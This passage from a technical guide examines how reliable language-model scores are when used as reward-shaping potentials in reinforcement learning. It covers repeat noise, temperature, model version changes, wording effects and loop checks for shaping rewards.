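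This explanation comes from earlier engineering work, and Zhu and Zhang tested part of it on their own server. They used software designed to make the output independent of batch size. When the server handled nothing else, repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time. With eight other streams of requests running, they disagreed 10.75% of the time, about as often as on the commercial services. Heavy load can therefore cause this much instability on at least one model and one type of machine, but the experiment can't show that load is the cause at commercial providers.

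Training an agent can create this kind of load, since it often runs many copies of the environment in parallel, all requesting scores. In Zhu and Zhang's test, a check on a quiet server would have underestimated the disagreement eightfold. Their figures also exclude replies that were not valid rankings, and counting all of those as disagreements raises the rates to 7.2% and 17%. A check that discards invalid replies may therefore miss much of the disagreement.

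An evaluation program may leave the temperature at a default above 0. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that never set a temperature for the model grading the answers, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when Tamba forced the software to consider only the most probable token.

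Some newer models don't let users set the temperature to 0. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, and according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with temperature 0. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had models with and without the option grade 23 students' programming notebooks five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts temperature 0, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which requires a temperature of at least 1, gave 13.0% the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer who switches to a newer and more capable model could get a noisier potential.

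The documentation may not reliably show which settings apply. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a provider's service behaved differently from its description, including one in which a model exceeded the limit on reply length 39-fold. Sending a few test requests before training is a better way to check.

### Why studies disagree about how noisy models are

Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, used scores from 0 to 1, the format closest to a typical language-model potential. Five models scored a company chatbot's answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores barely varied, and the two GPT-4o models were also more consistent than at temperature 1. The two Claude models were hardly more consistent at 0, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more. The effect of temperature therefore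 has to be measured for each model.

The instability was uneven, as in Zhu and Zhang's data. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score every time, but it scored a few 1 on some runs and 0 on others. In a shaping program, a state with such unstable scores could add or subtract the full value of the goal in a single visit. Completeness was the least stable of the three criteria, perhaps because deciding whether an answer "fully covers the information needed" takes more judgement than deciding whether it addresses the question. "How close is the agent to its goal?" may be similarly open to interpretation unless the prompt defines what counts as progress.

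Two larger experiments allow an estimate of σ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10, 50 times each at temperature 1. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, or 0.067 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. The standard deviation between repeats was 43 points, or 0.043 after rescaling. The σ of 0.05 in the key-and-door example was therefore realistic for these settings.

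Repeat noise was similar in the two experiments, but it made up only 7.8% of the variance in Sunkavalli's essay scores and 44.7% in Yagubyan's, whose two models had ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77. The main reason is that Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which averaged above 9 out of 10, so their true scores varied little. If the true scores had varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of about 0.95. Yagubyan's sample is the more relevant comparison for shaping, because consecutive states also tend to be similar.

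Repeatability also depends on the type of answer. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026), models judged whether students' mathematics explanations met specific criteria, answering only yes or no. Even at temperature 1, repeated decisions agreed closely, with a chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect. Clear cases get the same yes-or-no answer on nearly every call, and small changes in the model's estimate may never change that answer. A potential built from a few such questions would probably be more repeatable than a score with two decimal places, but it would stay constant for many steps at a time.

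Comparisons between two answers can look repeatable for a similar reason. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and had 16 of them repeat the comparisons three to five times, at temperature 0 and with caching off. The average reliability was 0.943 on ordinary chatbot answers and 0.911 on a harder set of mathematics, coding and other tasks, again with 1 as perfect. Yagubyan, by contrast, shuffled the order of the two answers between runs and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict. Because the prompts were not identical, that figure includes any preference for the first or second position.

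At temperature 0, Yagubyan's rates fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, though one task was still at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to server effects. Shuffling the order of the answers could also explain it, since a model that always prefers the first answer would then split its verdicts evenly between the two.

The re-scoring check can miss position bias. The most repeatable model in Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B, had a reliability of 0.992 but also the strongest preference for one position, which it chose in about 69% of comparisons. If a shaping program always put the new state in the same position, this model could pass the re-scoring check almost perfectly and still score the same state differently on arrival and departure.

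High repeatability doesn't require good judgement either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) ran two small models locally and had them score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average ratings of nine people, which would make them unsuitable for grading. Used as a potential, such scores might slow learning badly, but their errors would mostly cancel.

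### When the provider changes the model

A model can pass the check one week and give different scores the next because the provider has replaced it. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes do this without saying so. Zhu and Zhang found that model names containing a date continued to refer to the same version, while undated names could switch to a new one. They also cite Anthropic's documentation, which says that a dated model's weights stay the same but that changes to the systems that run it can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

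Sunkavalli made five comparisons between an older model and its successor, and the average essay score changed in all of them. The smallest change was 19 points out of 1,000, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The largest was a drop of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, on the same essays with the same instructions. These were announced versions, and a silent update might have a smaller effect.

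Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable change in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four sets of judgements. But accuracy can stay the same while some judgements change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Most of their tests also compared pairs of answers to see which was better, so a new version that scored everything 0.1 lower would give the same results.

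A uniform drop would be harmless for shaping too if the same model version supplied both scores for every visit. Scoring each state once per visit and reusing the score ensures this. If the state is scored again on departure, the update affects only visits in progress when it happens. If the provider moves requests to the new version gradually, the two calls may reach different versions at any point during the changeover, which adds noise.

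Stored scores are more dangerous because the model can change after they are saved. Suppose a program reuses stored scores for arrivals but makes fresh calls for departures, and a new model version scores every state 0.133 lower, the size of the drop between the two Sonnet versions. The agent then gains an extra 0.133 on every visit to a state with a stored score. At γ = 0.99, wandering among those states forever would earn a discounted total of about 13, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

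A replay buffer can create a milder version of the problem if it holds shaping rewards from before and after the update. The average scores for a state then cancel only if moves into the state and moves out of it have the same mix of old and new scores. That is unlikely when the agent's routes change as it learns.

Experimenters can detect an update by re-scoring a fixed set of descriptions at regular intervals and comparing each description's new score with its old one. Sunkavalli tested this method on the five version changes. Re-scoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but reliably detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. On a scale from 0 to 1, that shift is 0.019, almost the same as the gap that made wandering rewarding in the key-and-door world.

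## Does rewording the description change the score?

A model can pass the re-scoring check and still give the same state two different scores. For example, it may always return 0.5 for "the agent holds the key" and 0.6 for "the key has been collected". Zhu (2026) describes the same limit for models that grade answers in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Repeated calls with one prompt measure only the randomness in the model's output, so measuring how much the grades depend on phrasing requires varying the phrasing.

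### When the difference reaches the agent

The effect of that 0.1 on the agent depends on what determines the wording.

| What determines the wording | What happens to the difference in scores |
|---|---|
| The state alone | It is part of a fixed potential and cancels |
| Chance, with one text and one score per visit | It cancels within the visit |
| Chance, with a new text for every call | It averages to zero but adds noise |
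| The route or the last action, with one score per visit | It cancels in the return but can mislead some learners |
| Whether the agent is entering or leaving | It stays in the sum on every visit |

A program that fills in a fixed template belongs in the first row, but many descriptions contain more than the state. According to Zhang and colleagues, the conventional way to use a language model for decision-making tasks is to caption trajectories in text, and these captions include the route. Müller and Kudenko note that earlier language-model potentials depended on hand-written translations of states and actions into text, which are hard to write well for low-level actions. Their network scores images, so the wording of a prompt can affect only the network's training labels.

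A text-based game could easily produce different texts for entering and leaving the same state. Suppose the game prints "You pick up the small brass key" after a successful action, and the program uses this text as the arrival description. For the departure description, the program requests the inventory and gets "You are carrying: key". If the first text scores 0.1 higher, the agent gains about 0.1 each time it picks up the key. It can repeat this gain by dropping the key and picking it up again, unless the texts for dropping it produce an opposite difference.

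The effect of wording is harder to judge when the description depends on the agent's route. Suppose the agent can reach the key directly or by a detour, and the description says which route it took. If the model scores "key in hand" 0.5 after the direct route and 0.6 after the detour, the difference still cancels in the full return, as long as the model scores each visit only once.

But many learners update their estimates one move at a time instead of adding up a full return, and they may keep a single estimate for "key in hand", however the agent got there. That estimate averages the score subtracted on departure over both routes, while the score added on arrival still depends on the route. The detour then looks better by about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, that is enough for such a learner to prefer a detour seven steps longer than the direct route. A learner that also sees the description can avoid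 this problem by treating the two arrivals as different states.

### Writing descriptions that mean the same thing

The rewording check can use the same sample of states as the re-scoring check. The most important wordings are the ones the program produces, so the first step is to search its logs for states that it described differently on arrival and departure, after different actions, or when reached by different routes. An experimenter can then add variants that training might produce later, for instance after someone edits the template. These could reorder the facts, use synonyms, change "3 metres" to "300 cm", or switch from a list to prose.

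*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) describes four formats that a rewording test could copy. The first listed the possible actions, the goal, the agent's observation and its inventory on separate lines. The second changed their order, the third marked each part with tags, and the fourth put everything into ordinary prose.

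Changing one part of the wording at a time helps show which change causes failures. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded the actions and the objects in household instructions separately. "Put a book in sidetable" became "set a book in the sidetable" when they reworded the action, and "put a novel in the end table" when they reworded the objects. They could then trace most of the failures to the new object names.

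Every reworded description must identify the same state as the original. One way to check is to show a person the description with a list of similar states and ask which one it matches. "The key has been collected" might fail because it doesn't say who has the key. "The door can be opened" might mean that the door is locked and the agent has the key, or that the door was never locked.

Automatic paraphrases need the same scrutiny. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write its paraphrases and checked their meaning by hand only on a small scale. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, let a reviewer accept, edit or reject each altered text. The reviewers changed nothing in the altered answers and essays from three benchmarks. But when a model had to insert rule violations into long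 records of an agent's actions, the reviewers edited 14 of the 16 records. Inserting a violation is harder than paraphrasing, but descriptions that include the agent's history can be just as long.

Adding history to the description also needs its own comparison. A description that mentions two keys the agent has already tried contains useful information, which may justify a higher or lower score. Mixing this comparison with the others would count the effect of that information as a wording effect.

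Only the wording of the description should change; the rest of the prompt should stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires equivalent prompts to share the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. For the rewording check, the subgoal and the scale must also stay fixed.

The experimenter then scores every state under every wording several times, in shuffled order. Repeats are needed because a single call can't show whether an odd score came from the wording or from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination for this reason. With 50 states and six wordings, three runs would take 900 calls. Zhu calculates that three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate of the wording effect, so adding wordings is probably more useful than adding repeats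 for the same number of calls.

### Splitting the variance

Each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the state, an effect of the wording, an effect of that wording on that particular state, and repeat noise. If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

Var(score) = σ_b² + σ_w² + σ_bw² + σ².

As in the re-scoring check, σ_b² is the variance between states and σ² is the repeat variance. The new terms are σ_w², the variance from shifts that affect all states equally, and σ_bw², the variance from shifts that differ between states.

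The next table contains invented scores for the key-and-door world. Each is the average of three calls, and scores from repeated calls have a standard deviation of 0.03.

| State | List | Prose | Synonyms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Key in hand | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Door open | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

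The state-by-wording component is calculated from each score minus its row and column averages, plus the overall average. For "key in hand" in the list wording, this gives 0.43 − 0.50 − 0.47 + 0.50 = −0.04. The squares of all nine results add up to 0.0064. Dividing by (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4 gives 0.0016, of which 0.0009/3 = 0.0003 is repeat noise left after averaging three calls. Subtracting that noise leaves σ_bw² = 0.0013.

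The variance of the three column averages is 0.0009. Subtracting 0.0016/3 for the state-by-wording differences and the noise leaves a σ_w² of about 0.0004. The same correction to the variance of the row averages gives σ_b² = 0.0895.

| Component | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| State | 0.299 | 97.2% |
| Wording, same shift in every state | 0.019 | 0.4% |
| State by wording | 0.036 | 1.4% |
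| Repeat noise | 0.030 | 1.0% |

The wording share is below 2% only because the three states are so far apart. If the program picked one of these wordings at random for each call, the three smaller components would combine into noise of about 0.05, compared with the 0.03 that the re-scoring check would have measured.

The components can't show the direction of a shift because they treat the wordings as interchangeable. Comparing two columns directly does show it. The prose description scores higher than the list by 0.02 at the start, 0.10 with the key in hand and 0.06 with the door open. These differences are the sum of a uniform shift of 0.06 and a part that varies with the state, which is −0.04, +0.04 and 0 respectively.

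If the designer switches every description from the list to prose between episodes, the shaping rewards still cancel. The uniform part of the change doesn't affect the difference between one state's score and the next, but the varying part does, so the agent gets different guidance while learning. For example, the key now scores 0.32 more than the start instead of 0.24.

The shift is far more harmful if the program uses prose on arrival and the list on departure. The uniform part then makes arrival and departure scores differ by 0.06 in every state, three times the gap that rewarded wandering. Subtracting 0.06 from all arrival scores would remove the uniform part, but the varying part would remain. The agent would still receive about 0.04 per step for standing still while holding the key and nothing extra at the open door, which would give it an incentive to leave the door shut.

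### Evidence from models that judge answers

Researchers have tested rewording mostly on models that judge answers, and the results apply only partly to environment states. They show that wording can change scores and that some models and tasks are much more sensitive than others, but we can't infer from them how large the effect on a potential would be. A paraphrased essay may deserve a different score because style is part of its quality, whereas changing "holds" to "carries" in a caption doesn't bring an agent closer to its goal. Scores for states might therefore change less with rewording. But neighbouring states can be so similar that even a small wording effect would exceed the difference between their scores.

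Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, are the nearest equivalent to a potential, since most of them return a single number for a text. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the best with 28 kinds of altered input. In the original mathematical data, correct answers always used one format and wrong answers another. Swapping the formats cut accuracy at picking the correct answer from above 95% to 73% in one case. Ordinary paraphrases lowered accuracy less, by 5 to 12 percentage points for a reward model that the team trained in the standard way, depending on the type of question.

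Wu and colleagues also found changes that hardly affected the accuracy of the rankings but drastically altered the scores, probably because both answers' scores moved up or down together. Comparing two answers in the same style doesn't reveal such a shift, but if a shaping program described a state in one style on arrival and another on departure, the agent's reward would include the shift.

Dev and colleagues tested layout, paraphrase and exact repetition separately, with four models as judges. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges missed the expected score by an average of 0.83 points on exact copies and 0.95 on paraphrases, so most of the error on paraphrases was present without any rewording. For three changes to spacing and indentation, the average error was between 0.5 and 1.3 points. On a yes-or-no benchmark about misuse, the judges agreed with the expected verdict on 83%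 of exact copies and 58% of paraphrases, but on another about harmful content they agreed on 68% of exact copies and 72% of paraphrases. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout usually matters more than paraphrase. However, each test had only about ten items, which is a weak basis for a general rule, and the study compared the judges' scores with an expected score instead of each judge's own score for the original text.

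In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan also compared two equivalent sets of instructions. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases, though the answers being judged were close in quality and some of the changes could be due to random variation between repeated runs.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven models at temperature 0 with smaller changes to the instructions (typing errors, line breaks, or synonyms for five words). They used the ratings to estimate each item's underlying quality, then measured how much quality varied among items with the same rating. Their consistency statistic, C_V, measures how much this variation differs between versions of the instructions, and they accept values up to 0.10. Most values for text were below 0.30, but those for images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, and no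 model had acceptable values on every criterion. In a follow-up test, more detailed instructions generally reduced C_V.

C_V would be a poor choice for checking a potential. If a new wording raised every rating by one point, items that shared a rating would still share one, so C_V would barely change. But the same shift would reward an agent for wandering if it affected a state's rating only on arrival.

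Some studies find that wording hardly matters. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge. On multiple-choice questions, all the prompt effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also found that prompt choice had a small effect relative to other sources of variation.

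Messing's percentages describe the average score over a whole benchmark, where effects that differ between items largely cancel out, but a shaping reward depends on just two states. Another 12.4% of the variance in the safety benchmark came from wordings that affected one judge differently from another. In a program that uses a single model as its scorer, this would appear as a plain wording effect. The shares also depend on how different the items are, as in the key-and-door table. For the same reason, Zhu objects when Choi and colleagues treat a low reliability ratio as proof that a model can't judge.

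### Evidence from agents that read descriptions

Aissi and colleagues worked with descriptions of environment states, but their models chose actions instead of giving scores. They trained small language models, most of them with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to act in a grid world and in household tasks. A model trained on the first of their four formats could lose more than 30% of its success rate when it was given the same information in another format.

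They also compared the models' internal representations of the descriptions, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Before any training in the environment, descriptions of different states in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while descriptions of the same state in different formats had a similarity of 0.38 to 0.55. If a score depended on overall similarity, format would affect it more than progress would.

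But a model can represent two texts differently and still respond to them in the same way. When Aissi and colleagues trained the models on all four formats, the internal similarities hardly changed, yet success in the household tasks became much more even across formats. Finding out whether rewording changes the score therefore requires measuring the scores directly.

Kim and colleagues found that newer agents still have format-specific habits. Rewording the instructions reduced success by 21% to 52%. The trained agents with 7 billion parameters matched a synonym to the right object almost 80% of the time when given a full list of names, but they usually completed fewer than 20% of tasks worded with synonyms. *CHART* (2026) describes a search agent that had learned to run several searches at once but did so only when its instructions resembled those from training. A model that scores progress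 has usually not been trained on a single template in this way. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models without such training coped better with synonyms, though synonyms reduced their success too.

Because of the failure with synonyms, any set of rewordings used to test a potential should include synonyms for the objects named in the goal. For example, if the goal mentions a "novel" and the state description mentions a "book", the model may not raise the score when the agent picks up the book, even if it can identify a novel as a kind of book. If the two texts never change, the error is fixed and cancels. But if a captioner writes "book" when the agent arrives in a state and "novel" when it leaves, the model may give the higher score only on departure, and the program will then subtract a reward that it never gave.

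## Do the shaping rewards around a loop add up to the right value?

While the re-scoring and rewording checks test the model's scores for separate descriptions, a loop check tests the shaping rewards themselves. The experimenter moves the agent through several states and back to its starting point, adds up the shaping rewards the training program gives along the way, and compares the total with the value a true potential would produce. The total depends on the program's code as well as on the model, so this check can find mistakes that the other two can't, such as a forgotten discount factor.

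### The right total is usually not zero

Without discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop cancel completely, since the agent ends up no closer to its goal than before. In Klassen's row of positions, for example, a step right brings +3 and the step back brings −3. With a discount factor below 1, a small amount remains. Bahrpeyma points out that the theory allows shaping rewards around a cycle and guarantees only that no policy can raise its return by looping.

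In a loop of n steps, the last state is s₀ again, so the telescoping formula gives

γⁿΦ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀).

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door world carries the key around a loop of four squares with potentials of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.65.

| Move | Shaping reward F | Discount weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.0435 | 1 | 0.0435 |
| 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.0430 | 0.9900 | 0.0426 |
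| 0.70 → 0.65 | −0.0565 | 0.9801 | −0.0554 |
| 0.65 → 0.60 | −0.0560 | 0.9703 | −0.0543 |
| Total | −0.0260 | | −0.0236 |

The discounted total of −0.0236 equals −(1 − 0.99⁴) × 0.6, which is the total needed for the shaping to be neutral. From the first square, shaping lowers the agent's return by 0.6 over the rest of the episode, whatever route it takes. If the agent walks around the loop first, the shaping after the loop starts four steps later and lowers the return by only 0.99⁴ × 0.6 = 0.5764. The loop's total makes up the difference. If that total were zero, each lap would shrink the loss a little, and an agent that circled forever would avoid it entirely. An experimenter who expected zero would therefore reject a correct program and accept a faulty one.

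The undiscounted total is −(1 − γ) times the sum of the potentials around the loop. In this example, that is −0.01 × 2.60 = −0.026, which is close to the discounted total, but the undiscounted total depends on every state in the loop. Anyone who takes shaping totals from a training log should check which sum the program records.

Both totals change sign if the potentials are negative. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses minus the distance to the goal as a potential, scaled to −1 at the start. A six-step loop from the start then adds up to about +0.06, and the agent earns a small reward for standing still. These positive rewards are also correct, because shaping with a negative potential adds a fixed gain to every episode, and an agent that loops first waits longer for the rest of that gain.

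The *loop residual* is the discounted total minus the required value:

loop residual = Σ γᵗFₜ + (1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀).

The loop sum is zero for a true potential. If it is positive, the agent gains by walking around the loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar demonstrated the harm this can do by rewarding some agents for every increase in potential without penalizing decreases. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including turns, and earned up to 0.118 per lap. Repeated forever, that is worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned its task, and when they always took the action they rated highest, nearly every episode contained a loop.

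### Which loops would prove that a potential exists?

One loop with the right total is weak evidence, because errors elsewhere would not affect it. Jenner and colleagues show that it would be enough for any two paths with the same start, end and length to have the same discounted sum. They call a reward function with this property *finitely conservative*. The lengths must match because discounting makes the sum depend on the number of steps. A four-step route and a six-step route from the same start to a state with a potential of 0.8 have shaping totals that differ by 0.015 even when nothing is wrong.

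Every true potential passes this test. Conversely, if all pairs of equal-length paths agree, the shaping reward must come from a potential, provided that γ is between 0 and 1 and the agent can wait in some state from which it can reach every other state. The proof uses waiting to pad a shorter path until it is as long as the other. An experimenter can do the same if the environment has an action that does nothing.

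Nobody can test every pair of paths in a realistic environment, so Jenner and colleagues also give a smaller test. A *diamond* is a pair of two-step routes between the same states, such as right then up and up then right. The *curl* of a diamond is the difference between the discounted sums of shaping reward along its two routes. If every diamond has zero curl, the shaping reward comes from a bounded potential, provided that after any two moves from the same state, the agent can reach a common state in one more step. This condition holds wherever the agent can undo each move in one step, because both routes can return to the start, but it can fail if the agent can fall into a pit that ends the episode.

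The theorem assumes exact numbers, and when scores are noisy, a test that uses only diamonds can miss a serious fault. Suppose states A, B and C are each one step apart. The shaping rewards contain an extra 0.1 for moving from A to B, B to C or C to A, and an extra −0.1 for each move in the other direction. An agent that keeps circling from A to B to C and back to A gains 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.9801) = 0.297 per lap. The only diamonds here are trips out and back, such as A–B–A and A–C–A, and their sums differ by 0.002. The difference is nonzero, as the theorem predicts, but noise of 0.05 per score would hide it. A practical test should therefore include longer loops as well as diamonds.

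Some moves, such as breaking a crate, can't be undone, so the agent can't complete a loop that includes them. The experimenter can instead compare two equal-length routes between the same two states, for example by having the agent break two crates in either order. With a true potential, the discounted shaping rewards along each route add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so the difference between the two totals should be zero. The experimenter can check this without knowing any of the potentials.

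### Walking the loop in a simulator

The experimenter first saves the simulator's complete state. The agent then follows a fixed list of actions that should bring it back to where it started, while the training program calculates shaping rewards as usual. The experimenter then restores the saved state and repeats the lap with fresh model calls. Restoring the state should not generate a shaping reward, because it is not a move by the agent. If actions sometimes fail at random, the experimenter should discard laps that end somewhere else.

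A loop is closed only when the agent's square, the direction it faces, the inventory, the doors, any timers and any hidden variables have all returned to their starting values. Comparing the saved state with the final state field by field will show whether they have.

A hidden variable is easy to overlook when it belongs to the reward program instead of the environment. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) discusses bonuses that an agent receives only once, on reaching a milestone. These bonuses can't accumulate over repeated laps, but they can still change which path the agent prefers. The test will miss the bonus if the loop starts after the agent has collected it. If the loop starts before, the first lap will include the bonus and later laps won't. The record of which milestones the agent has reached is therefore part of the state.

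A step counter never returns to its starting value. This doesn't matter if the counter doesn't affect the description or the reward, but a description that mentions the remaining time changes with every lap. Comparing the first and last descriptions reveals such cases. If the description has changed but the rest of the state has returned to where it started, the change in wording may have caused the residual.

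Scorers that read the whole history have a more basic problem, because a history never repeats. Bahrpeyma notes that a guarantee for such a potential generally has to be stated over histories instead of environment states. The experimenter can still test whether the scores match up along any path, closed or not. If Dₜ is the score that the program subtracts when the agent leaves the state at step t, the total over n steps should be

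Σ γᵗFₜ = γⁿDₙ − D₀.

This *open-path test* finds mismatches between arrival and departure scores, but it can't show whether the model gives a square the same score after two different histories.

It makes sense to run the first laps with a lookup table instead of the language model. A table that returns a fixed, arbitrary number for each state is a true potential, so any residual larger than rounding error must come from the code. If the prompt includes a subgoal, the table needs a different number for each combination of state and subgoal. This test would catch both published cases described below.

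Laps with the real model should use the same prompts, caching and parallel requests as training. Good loops to test include those that change something and then undo it, such as picking up the key and dropping it, or opening and closing the door. Loops from the agent's own training runs are also useful, since the agent can learn to exploit them. Those runs should contain plenty of them. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task of crossing a line of lava, 30% of the steps taken by agents with a straight-line-distance potential led to a state they had already visited, compared with 9% for agents with a potential based on the shortest walkable path.

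### How noise builds up, and why direction matters

The experimenter doesn't know Φ(s₀) exactly and has to use a score for it. If that is D₀, the score the program subtracts on the first move, the residual becomes

γⁿ(Aₙ − D₀) + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ − Dₜ),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to n − 1 and Aₜ is the score on arrival.

With once-per-visit scoring, the arrival and departure scores are equal in every state along the way, so those states add nothing to the residual. Only the starting state contributes, because the agent visits it twice and the model scores each visit separately. For short loops and γ near 1, the residual therefore has a variance of about 2σ², however many states the loop contains. With twice-per-visit scoring, all n differences remain and the variance is about 2nσ². For σ = 0.05 and four steps, the standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.14. Both are much larger than the magnitude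 of the required total, −0.0236, so a single lap can't distinguish a correct total from zero.

Over a loop of n steps, an arrival–departure gap of b adds about nb to the average residual, so a gap of 0.02 adds about 0.08 over four steps. This error grows with each additional lap. The noise under once-per-visit scoring doesn't grow this way, because whatever the agent gains when it returns to the starting square is subtracted when it leaves again.

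Walking the loop in both directions helps identify the cause. An arrival–departure gap adds the same amount in either direction, because the agent enters and leaves the same states. A *cyclic preference*, in which the model rates B above A, C above B, and A above C, adds reward in one direction and subtracts it in the other. The table shows average residuals for a four-step loop, rounded to two decimal places.

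| Cause | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival score 0.02 higher in every state | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Cyclic preference worth 0.08 per lap | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Both | +0.16 | 0.00 |

Half the sum of the two residuals estimates the effect of the gap, and half the difference estimates the effect of the cyclic preference. The estimates are approximate because discounting weights the states differently in each direction. When both faults are present, an experimenter who tests only the anticlockwise direction will find nothing wrong. But the agent can still go clockwise, and at γ = 0.99 circling that way forever would earn it about 4, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

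Cyclic preferences can't occur if the model scores each state on its own and always gives it the same number. If B's number is higher than A's and C's is higher than B's, then C's must be higher than A's. Cycles become possible when a state's score depends on the state next to it in the prompt, or when the program asks the model directly how much progress the last move made. Müller and Kudenko's model compares pairs of images, but they avoid cycles because the network they train on the model's answers has to give each image a single number.

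### Do models judge in circles?

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cyclic preferences by having four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle. But eight summaries make 56 such groups, so a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share of documents reached two thirds with one model. The highest share of cyclic groups for a single document was 30%, more than the 25% expected from coin tosses.

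That difference between the two percentages matters for shaping because an agent that explores for millions of steps tries a great many loops and can exploit any one that yields a net shaping reward. A low average rate of cycles is therefore weak reassurance.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates for long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It excludes some groups of three as untestable, such as those where one answer wins both of its comparisons and no cycle is possible. This raises the percentages, so they aren't directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's.

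A preference for the first or second position can also produce cycles. Gupta and Kumar made 40,320 calls, which works out at three per pair, so they can't have tested both orders equally often. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which calls cyclic inconsistency "pervasive", treats sensitivity to order as a separate problem. If a loop check always puts the new state in the same position, a preference for that position would produce a gap with the same sign in both directions.

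Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked for every comparison in both orders, which lets us estimate how much each problem contributes. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave incompatible verdicts in the two orders for 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14% and 44%. Some of these contradictions must be random, because the models ran at their default temperatures.

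Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.08. Resolving contradictions between the two orders takes at least one change per contradictory pair, or 3.75 on average, which leaves only 0.33 for any remaining cycles. This remainder was between about 0.2 and 0.9 for all thirteen models. Order effects and randomness were therefore much more common than clear cycles, so an arrival–departure gap is probably the first concern for a program that puts both states in one prompt.

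Cycles may arise because a model changes its criteria from one comparison to the next. It might judge one pair of states by distance to the door and another by whether the agent has the key. Feng and colleagues tested this by having models write their criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. Contradictions between orders fell by 16%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11%. Shifting criteria seem to explain some of the inconsistency, but not most of it.

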